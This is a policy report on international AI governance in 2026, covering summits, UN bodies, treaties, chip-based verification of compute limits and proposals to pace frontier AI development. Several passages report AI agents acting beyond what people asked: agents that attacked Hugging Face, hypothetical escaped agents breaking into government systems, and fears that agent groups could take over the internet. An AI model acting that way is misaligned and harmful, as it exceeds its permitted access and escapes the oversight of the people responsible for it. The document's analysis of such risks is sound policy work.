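The two later summits gave less attention to catastrophic risks. The name also changed, from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris in February 2025 and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi in February 2026. In Paris, the EU and about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did the EU. The declaration mostly lists voluntary initiatives, which explains how the American delegation could endorse it in the same week that it rejected global governance in a speech.

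### The United Nations

The United Nations has two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 experts, who serve for three years and publish an annual report. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tanner and colleagues report that the panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

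The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, deals with policy. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva in July, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. The dialogue cannot pass binding rules, and the General Assembly has so far given it a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent a working-level representative, a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and AI adoption. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

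The more than 1,500 written submissions received before the Geneva session help to explain why safety rules are hard to agree on in a forum of this size. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help for poorer countries with computing, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. A country with no frontier developer and little computing power may reasonably want access to AI before limits on it.

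António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked for much more on 23 November: a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His request creates no obligation, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it. The Security Council could impose duties on every member state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. It discussed AI in September, when the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors.

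### A treaty, a network and a call from Paris

The only binding treaty among these agreements is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Governments that ratify the convention must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, reduce those risks, and give people a way to challenge harmful uses. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

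The EU, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed the convention, as did the United States under Biden, but China has not. The convention would do little about most cross-border problems even if all three powers ratified it. It applies fully to public authorities and companies working for them, but each government can choose how to deal with other private companies. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. It sets no tests for frontier models and no rules on publishing their weights.

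A network of government AI safety institutes does the most practical work on testing. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded it in San Francisco in November 2024. Institutes from several of these countries have tested the same models and agents in different languages to learn how much a small change in method alters the results. This work is slow, but without it one country cannot rely on another's tests. The network cannot order a developer to do anything. In late 2025, its members dropped "safety" from its name and began to call it a network for AI measurement, evaluation and science. China has set up its own AI safety association but does not belong to the network, so the institutes' methods have no official link to the tests that Chinese regulators use.

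The newest declaration is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Unlike the American-Chinese channel, the call includes both companies and governments in its arrangement on incidents. OpenAI's signature may be more useful for this purpose than another government's, because OpenAI would be the first to know if one of its agents escaped.

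### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The two newest blocs are mainly about access to technology. The United States launched one of them, Pax Silica, in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on supply chains. By the end of June 2026, the declaration had 24 signatories, including the EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

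Pax Silica has funding, which most of the safety initiatives lack. In July, the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million, using funds from an American law on chip manufacturing. The first, a pilot with Panama's ports and customs service, would verify where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from so that trusted shipments can move faster. Its present purpose is trade, but a system like this might one day help governments keep track of advanced chips.

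By July 2026, 29 signatories had agreed to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization as a formal international organisation, with headquarters planned in Shanghai. On paper, this makes it a more substantial institution than Pax Silica. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation. China's planning agency also published an action plan for international cooperation in eight areas, from computing to "security governance". The organisation could eventually work on safety standards, but its founders have mostly promoted it as a way for more countries to benefit from AI.

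China and the United States object to each other's approach to AI governance. On 16 November, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an agreement on AI supply chains that the United States had signed with nine countries. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide it by ideology or form closed and exclusive "small circles", according to 曾 (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI.

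### Who belongs to what

The table shows what each arrangement adds to the four kinds of coordination: tests, rules, pace and information.

| Arrangement | United States | EU | China | Legal force | What it coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Yes | No | Yes | None; two separate statements | Information, once it works; perhaps tests |
| Understanding on military AI | Yes, according to Bessent | No | Not confirmed in the same words | None | A rule on use, if both sides accept it |
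| Summits, Bletchley to New Delhi | Yes, but did not sign in Paris | Yes | Yes, but did not sign the Seoul statements | None | Information |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Takes part; voted against the panel's appointment | Takes part; its member states belong | Yes | None | Information |
| Council of Europe convention | Signed | Signed | No | Binding on countries that ratify it, once in force | Rules |
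| Network of AI safety institutes | Yes | Yes | No | None | Tests |
| Paris Call | No | Through France | No | None | Information and tests |
| Pax Silica | Yes | Yes | No | None | Supply chains, none of the four |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | No | No | Yes | An agreement among its members | Development and access; perhaps rules later |

No arrangement in the table covers the pace of AI development. The closest was the companies' promise in Seoul not to develop models whose risks they could not control, which no government enforces. Sharing information is the most common kind of coordination, probably because a government can share a report without changing its laws or slowing its companies. Coordination on tests is the next most common, but the network that does the most work on them has no Chinese member. The only binding rules protect human rights in general terms and were not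 written to address runaway agents.

### Europe outside the room

The EU has joined most of the multilateral arrangements in the table. It gives up relatively little by joining, because its own AI Act already goes further than most of the declarations and a global rule would mostly constrain companies based elsewhere.

None of these memberships gives the EU a place in the American-Chinese channel. If Washington warned Beijing about an escaped agent, neither would have to tell Brussels, even if the agent was running on a server in Finland. Europeans were in a similar position during the Cold War. The cable for the 1963 hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, but only the United States and the Soviet Union could use it.

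Keeping a crisis line small has advantages. Two governments can agree on a message faster than thirty can, and each is more likely to admit an embarrassing failure if few others will hear of it. The EU also has a source of information that Beijing lacks. Under the AI Act's reporting duty, the AI Office could learn about an American failure from the company itself, perhaps before the two governments had agreed on what to say.

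Europe's exclusion from the dialogue may matter more for definitions of AI risk than for warnings. Yuyuan Tantian says the dialogue's first task is to agree on a shared classification of AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. If the United States and China agreed on one, developers in both countries would have a strong reason to use it, and the EU might have to adapt its own categories to a classification it did not help write. The Fudan analysts suggest that Bessent sees the talks partly as a model that could influence regulation in places such as the EU. He has said that the United States would build American values into its AI practices and then "roll those out to the world".

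Membership of Pax Silica makes it harder for the EU to act as a neutral go-between. China can cite it as evidence that Europe has chosen a side, at least on chips and minerals. European governments would answer, correctly, that they need secure supplies and can still work with China at the United Nations. China's own summits and ministerial meetings also remain open to Europeans.

### Declarations or habits?

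Sceptics can point to three years of declarations that have not stopped any company from releasing a model. Governments have also been inconsistent about the measures they agreed. At Évian, for example, the G7 leaders adopted nine declarations without mentioning the reporting framework for AI developers that their countries had updated a month earlier. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion of the summer's meetings, in which participants found the UN dialogue encouraging but said the debate had stayed abstract.

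Competition makes deeper agreements unlikely for now. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Bessent expressed both concerns in his interview after Shenzhen, when he praised the military understanding and called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

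Other specialists think regular contact is valuable even before there is an agreement to sign. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. It was written as the September summit ended, when the meeting seemed to have produced no formal agreement on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be "an important starting point".

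The history of arms control gives this view some support. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for eight years before they agreed on which nuclear accidents to report, and both had already used it by then, for example during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. Officials who know one another can also clear up misunderstandings that the written rules don't cover. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry by accident, it would look much like an American intelligence operation, and a phone call from someone the Chinese officials already trusted might be the only quick way to convince them that it wasn't.

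The Geneva dialogue is the main reason for doubt. It was also meant to lead to regular talks, but it ended after one meeting because a new administration brought in different people and priorities. The present talks depend heavily on Trump, Xi and Bessent. They have gone further than the Geneva talks did, with three meetings of the leaders in about six months and a fourth planned, but they have not yet produced an office that would keep working if Bessent left. The two governments could create one without slowing any company or giving up any advantage in AI, so competition alone cannot explain the lack of visible progress since September.

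## Could an agreement be verified?

None of the agreements so far limits how powerful a model a country may build, and governments would be unlikely to accept such a limit without a way to check that their rivals were complying. During the Cold War, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles. AI is harder to inspect because ideas can't be counted and a finished model fits on a few hard drives, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement start with the chips.

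### Why chips?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that governments can stop a buyer from getting chips, and that a treaty can express a limit as a number of operations. Electricity use alone is a poor sign of AI training, because smelters and hospitals use electricity too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes accounting for computing power itself. Inspectors would check that permitted work explains all the computing done on a country's large clusters.

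Few companies can make AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists TSMC, ASML and only three producers of the fast memory these chips need. China's chip industry complicates verification, since American officials would want to count Huawei's chips as carefully as Nvidia's.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out 15 articles for a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades.

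| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Medium-sized runs, from 10²² operations | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chip clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in declared, monitored facilities within 120 days |
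| New AI chips | Tracked from the factory to a declared facility |
| Suspected sites | Access within 24 hours of an approved request, at most 20 times a year in each country |
| Research | Bans or monitoring for work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or improves AI chips |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and the removal or disabling of the country's large clusters |

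The main threshold is low, at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations as the threshold allows, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. Under the agreement, people could keep using those models but could not train them much further. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

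Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the cluster limit would affect very few private individuals. It would still be hard to enforce. The text gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but according to a table in the appendix, finding the smallest ones is expected to take until the second year.

The rule on surprise inspections has a more serious weakness. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus, so as written, either country could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them everything the treaty's technical body learns. If a country still cheated, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack its data centres.

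### From operations to chips and days

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose it achieves 40% of that in real training, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. One chip would then need 10²⁴ ÷ (0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 billion seconds, or about 79 years, to reach the draft's main threshold of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand chips would need about 29 days, and 16 chips about five years.

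| Chips | 10²³ operations | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9½ months |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years rather than five, because they assume 50% utilisation and a faster, less precise number format. On either estimate, someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size could complete a banned training run, but it would take years.

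The threshold largely determines what inspectors have to find. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, ban only training runs above 10²⁷ operations. To enforce that limit, inspectors would mainly need to find sites with around 100,000 chips. This limit would be much easier to check than the November draft's, but it would allow training runs a thousand times as large.

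Better algorithms let developers train more capable models without crossing a fixed threshold. Suppose researchers discover methods that need only a tenth of the computing for the same result. A developer could then stay just under 10²⁴ operations and train a model that would previously have taken almost 10²⁵. To keep covering the same models, governments would have to lower the threshold to 10²³, which 100 chips can reach in 29 days.

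Scher and colleagues put the historical rate of improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take roughly two years. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

### Three jobs for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They sort the measures in eight earlier proposals by purpose. Inspectors must check that declared chips are used only for permitted work, that new chips go to declared sites, and that no large cluster stays hidden. The proposals focus mostly on declared chips.

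#### Watching declared chips

The simplest method is to put inspectors and cameras in data centres. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. But an inspector cannot tell by looking at busy chips whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, describe six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. They call the methods layers because one may catch what another misses.

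| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips record their own activity | Each side must trust the chip's maker, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the readings with the work the operator has declared | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
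| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each country uses its own spies and satellites | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster spent March answering customers' questions. Inspectors could repeat a random sample of that work and check whether they got the same answers. They could then use power readings to estimate how much computing the cluster did in total. If the declared work accounted for only 70% of that total, the operator would have to explain the rest.

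A full declaration would include a model's weights, code and training data, which are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest checking them on a small cluster that both sides have secured. The files would go in, and only a short result, such as "pass", would come out. Confidential Computing, a security feature in some chips, could serve a similar purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. However, Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

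Trust in the equipment is a separate problem, because the United States and China would each have little reason to believe reports from the other's chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data entering and leaving a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The record would give inspectors raw evidence about declared clusters but would not help them find undeclared ones.

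If these methods left too much doubt, the November draft would require the operator to switch the chips off while inspectors checked that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this shutdown as the reliable fallback. It needs little new technology, but it stops all permitted work.

#### Tracking new chips

Inspectors would follow each chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Ansari rates a chip registry as "near-term", meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research. Ansari gives the same rating to software that estimates a chip's location from the time its signals take to reach known servers. By one estimate, such a system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

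Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to work for now, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at the few factories that exist. This judgement covers only technical feasibility and leaves out the commercial and political consequences of stopping an industry that much of the world economy depends on.

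A complete registry would show how many chips a country makes and who receives them, including its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The November draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites. That might make the treaty easier to sign, but it would also limit foreign inspectors' access to the sites that rival countries worry about most.

#### Finding hidden chips

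Chips already in use are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

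Satellites can find the largest AI data centres without the host country's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hotel or hospital. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

The 10,000-chip figure rests on only one open-source study of a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the study's sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten warn that a government might manage to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

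By the earlier calculation, a site with 10,000 chips could complete a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in three days, and a site with 1,000 chips could do it in a month. Satellites alone therefore cannot enforce the November draft. Its success would depend on sales records, informants and intelligence, all of which become less useful as sites get smaller and fewer people know about them.

An inspection could also expose secret military work unrelated to the agreement, and a government that presents evidence against a rival may reveal how it obtained that evidence.

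### Verifying limits on research

Chip limits alone would not stop progress, because better algorithms would get more out of every permitted operation. The draft therefore restricts research as well. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), the draft's lead author lists 28 measures governments might use to enforce the research restrictions, but remains uncertain how well they would work.

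The main difficulty is that important research can require little computing power. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The November draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so people could do much of this research without being monitored. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all of these clusters.

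Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need a big cluster because many ideas that work on a few chips fail on thousands. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored clusters and look for unfamiliar methods. The draft would enforce this with a list of approved techniques for runs above 10²² operations. Inspectors might then detect a secret discovery when someone tried to use it at scale.

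Relatively few people can do frontier research, perhaps tens of thousands, so governments could interview many of them and notice if several experts left their jobs at once. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It offers them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. For known AI companies, Scher prefers that software review the code and that human inspectors look only when it finds something suspicious.

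These checks would intrude on people's lives far more than counting chips would. Inspectors might read researchers' code and notes, monitor their work computers and question them about colleagues. Scher acknowledges that a government could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

AI systems that do research would make secret projects harder to detect. A government could copy a capable model onto a hidden cluster and employ fewer human experts, leaving fewer people who could reveal the project. Scher expects AI to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. The November draft assumed that running existing models would do little to advance the development of superintelligence. If that is no longer true, inspectors would have to monitor what models are used for as well as how developers train them.

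A ban might still have a large effect without reliable inspections. Scher guesses that making frontier research illegal would reduce worldwide effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative. It is also little reason to expect a ban to stop secret government projects, since the state running the project would be responsible for enforcing the ban.

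### What is ready?

Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware measures are the broadest survey of what works. The table gives some examples.

| Readiness | Examples | State of the technology |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring | Already in use for other purposes |
| Needs engineering | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location, identity checks on cloud customers | Needs no fundamental research |
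| Needs research | Tamper-resistant counters in chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches | Plausible designs without working prototypes |
| Speculative | Large training runs that start only after several governments approve them electronically | A concept |

Ansari based these ratings on published papers rather than tests, and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. Even so, a rating of "usable now" can overstate how ready a method is. For example, software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but only in a cooperative setting. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to deceive it.

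Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 interviews with experts. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get around the chip and sensor layers until those layers are developed much further. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness is hard to predict. The scheme is mainly for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, and it was not designed to police clusters of 16 chips.

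Inspectors could therefore confirm today that a large declared data centre exists, count its chips and check whether they are switched on. They could not yet reliably tell what thousands of running chips are computing if the operator wanted to mislead them. No one has shown how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave this question out of their analysis.

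Secure counters and similar features may arrive too late to help with a low threshold. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips. Scher and colleagues give two to five years for development, and hope that adding the features to existing chips would take only one or two years more. The two development estimates are not independent, because both papers rely on work by Onni Aarne and colleagues.

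On Ansari's figures, the wait for better chips would be at least five and a half years. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given result would fall by a factor of about 400 over that period. Sixteen chips could then do in about four days what takes them five years now. To avoid this, the November draft would restrict research and start with human inspectors instead of waiting for better chips.

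### Agreements that need less checking

How much verification an agreement needs depends largely on what a country could gain by cheating. A government that secretly broke a halt might gain a lasting lead in AI. If it failed to warn a rival that an escaped AI agent had broken into the rival's systems, it would avoid some embarrassment but gain no lead, and the rival might discover the break-in itself. A channel for incident warnings can therefore be useful even if governments withhold some warnings.

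Scher and colleagues suggest a similar order of steps towards a treaty. Secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs come first, and limits with formal verification come later.

| Agreement | What the other side would need to check | Could it do so now? |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Very little in advance | Yes |
| Advance notice of very large training runs | Whether a country has left any out | Partly, through satellites and intelligence |
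| Testing before release | Whether the tested model is the one the company released | Only in small pilots or with the company's cooperation |
| A ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations | What the largest clusters are doing, and whether any very large ones are hidden | Partly; inspectors can count chips but cannot yet reliably identify their work |
| The November draft's ban above 10²⁴ operations | The same, for far smaller clusters | No, unless countries switched off many chips and trusted that few remained hidden |
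| Limits on research | What people and AI systems are working on, even on a few chips | No |

Testing before release is easier to verify than a halt because the developer only has to prove that it ran the tests, which it can do by showing inspectors one model and one set of results. To verify a halt, inspectors have to establish that nobody anywhere in the country is continuing the halted work.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI treaty on the same principle would cover only clusters large enough for the parties to detect, probably closer to 100,000 chips than to 16. The parties would have to accept whatever developers could do with smaller clusters, and that would increase each year as algorithms improved.

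## Which agreements could such different strategies support?

Inspectors can check whether a government keeps an agreement, but the government first needs a reason to sign it. The table lists six possible agreements, from the least demanding to the most. Governments have not published their terms for most of them, so the entries are estimates based on current policies.

| Agreement | United States | European Union | China |
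|---|---|---|---|
| Defined incident warnings | Gains notice of attacks that involve Chinese models; gives up some secrecy about its companies' failures | Gains warnings, if it takes part; gives up very little | Gains notice of escaped American agents; gives up some control over news of its own failures |
| Shared testing methods | Gains knowledge of Chinese tests; reveals some of its own | Gains methods its AI Office lacks; gives up little | Gains Western methods; reveals more about its models |
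| Common prohibited uses | Gains limits on Chinese weapons; gives up some military freedom | Spreads bans it already has; its members give up some military freedom | Gains limits on American weapons; gives up some military and police freedom |
| Mutual recognition of tests | Gains quicker approval abroad for its companies; gives up its own check on some foreign models | Gets new models sooner; gives up its own check on them | Gains trust for its models abroad; gives up secrecy about weights and training |
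| Agreed pacing | Gains time for safety work; gives up speed and perhaps its lead | Gains time to prepare; gives up little at present | Gains protection from a sudden American breakthrough; may have to accept second place |
| Moratorium | Avoids a disaster caused by either side's superintelligence; gives up the main benefit of its lead | Gains the same safety at the lowest cost; gives up hopes of its own frontier industry | Gains the same safety; gives up its chance to overtake |

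### Warnings and shared tests

The United States and China have agreed to incident warnings in principle but have not defined them. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed that the two countries use their September talks to find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share research.

Common rules have some support in China too. On 16 November, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance (青原, 2026). It criticises the differences between countries' rules for reporting and disclosing flaws in AI models. According to the essay, a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and conflicting rules delayed the response.

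Current laws in China, the United States and the EU would make it harder to share reports of AI incidents. Since 2021, China has barred people from giving details of an undisclosed software flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A Chinese company that caught an escaped American AI agent using such a flaw would need an exception to tell the US government about it. No US federal law requires companies to report incidents. The EU does require reports, but its AI Office would need a confidentiality arrangement before it could share them with Washington or Beijing.

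Shared testing requires more from governments, because a test can reveal what they know. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and start preparing ways to verify them. It also recommends that national AI institutes work together on the risks of automated AI research.

The clearest conflict is with the NSA's classified hacking benchmark. American and Chinese officials could avoid it by starting with tests of control, such as whether an agent stops when told to or stays inside its test environment. These tests reveal much less about how to attack a computer than a hacking benchmark does.

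### Bans and mutual recognition

Xi and Biden's understanding on nuclear weapons is an example of countries agreeing to prohibit a particular use of AI. The Global Call for AI Red Lines of September 2025, signed by more than 200 prominent scientists, politicians and others, asked governments to agree on a wider set of prohibitions by the end of 2026.

The three powers would find it easiest to ban uses that none of them wants, such as helping terrorists to make a biological weapon. Bans on uses that governments value would be harder. The AI Act bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police, so applying the European list in China would interfere with policing there. A strict ban on autonomous weapons would conflict with American policy, which requires human judgment but not human approval of every shot. The *Qiushi* essay acknowledges that countries draw their ethical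 lines in different places on weapons, deepfakes and data. It attributes these differences to a Western emphasis on individual rights and a greater emphasis on fair development elsewhere.

Under mutual recognition, one government would accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests. The essay lists the lack of a basis for mutual recognition, particularly of audits and risk categories, among the failures of current governance. But the process is slow even between allies. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, and the United States did not accept the inspectors of every EU country until 2019. Methods of testing AI also change much more than methods of inspecting factories.

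China would be harder to include. Chatham House argues that Beijing cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. The United States and the EU do not need a Chinese test of a model's political answers. A realistic first version would cover a few tests and join the EU with the United Kingdom or Japan, or with the United States if Washington were willing to publish a standard.

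### The July letter

Employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints the text with 1,224 signatories. Fudenberg and Koh cite a later total of 1,386.

The letter says that leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

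The letter's signatories want the ability to slow down later but do not ask anyone to slow down now. People could therefore sign without agreeing on when, or whether, a slowdown would be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, said he did not know whether one would be needed but thought it negligent to have no plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter understated the danger by calling a possible threat to humanity's survival "emerging risks".

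OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By an early count, the signatories included about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on LinkedIn employee totals. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among them. By September, Pachocki was writing that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

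American state lawmakers wanted AI companies to act before governments did. In a letter available from the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on all frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately and to let third parties verify it.

### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, the plan Dario Amodei published on 12 September 2026, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that a group of agents could pursue a goal together in ways nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

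The plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, the same kind of access as employees. They check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
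3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want to halt training, but he thinks even one or two extra years before AI reaches a critical level would greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now study real misbehaviour in capable models. They would have learned much less from a pause in 2023.

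On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, listing five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader pacing. The speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic will begin with 14. Anthropic is also delaying the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks.

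In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers 14 days absurdly short. He compares AI development to driving near a cliff in thick fog at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he should stop the car.

Häggström assumes that runaway self-improvement might take six more generations of Anthropic's models. Over those generations, Anthropic's own 14-day wait would add up to 84 days, and the proposed legal wait would add up to 12 to 18 months. Only the legal wait could provide roughly the extra year that Amodei wants. The actual delays could be shorter, because researchers could continue working with older models during each wait.

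### Would pacing protect the leaders?

Amodei leads a company with much to lose if a rival overtakes it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry set its own limits. When Amodei published the first essay, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, because supervisors can rely on the threat of serious government penalties.

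This objection is strongest against the first two steps while they remain voluntary. It is weaker against Amodei's November proposal, which would establish binding law and let states pass stricter rules.

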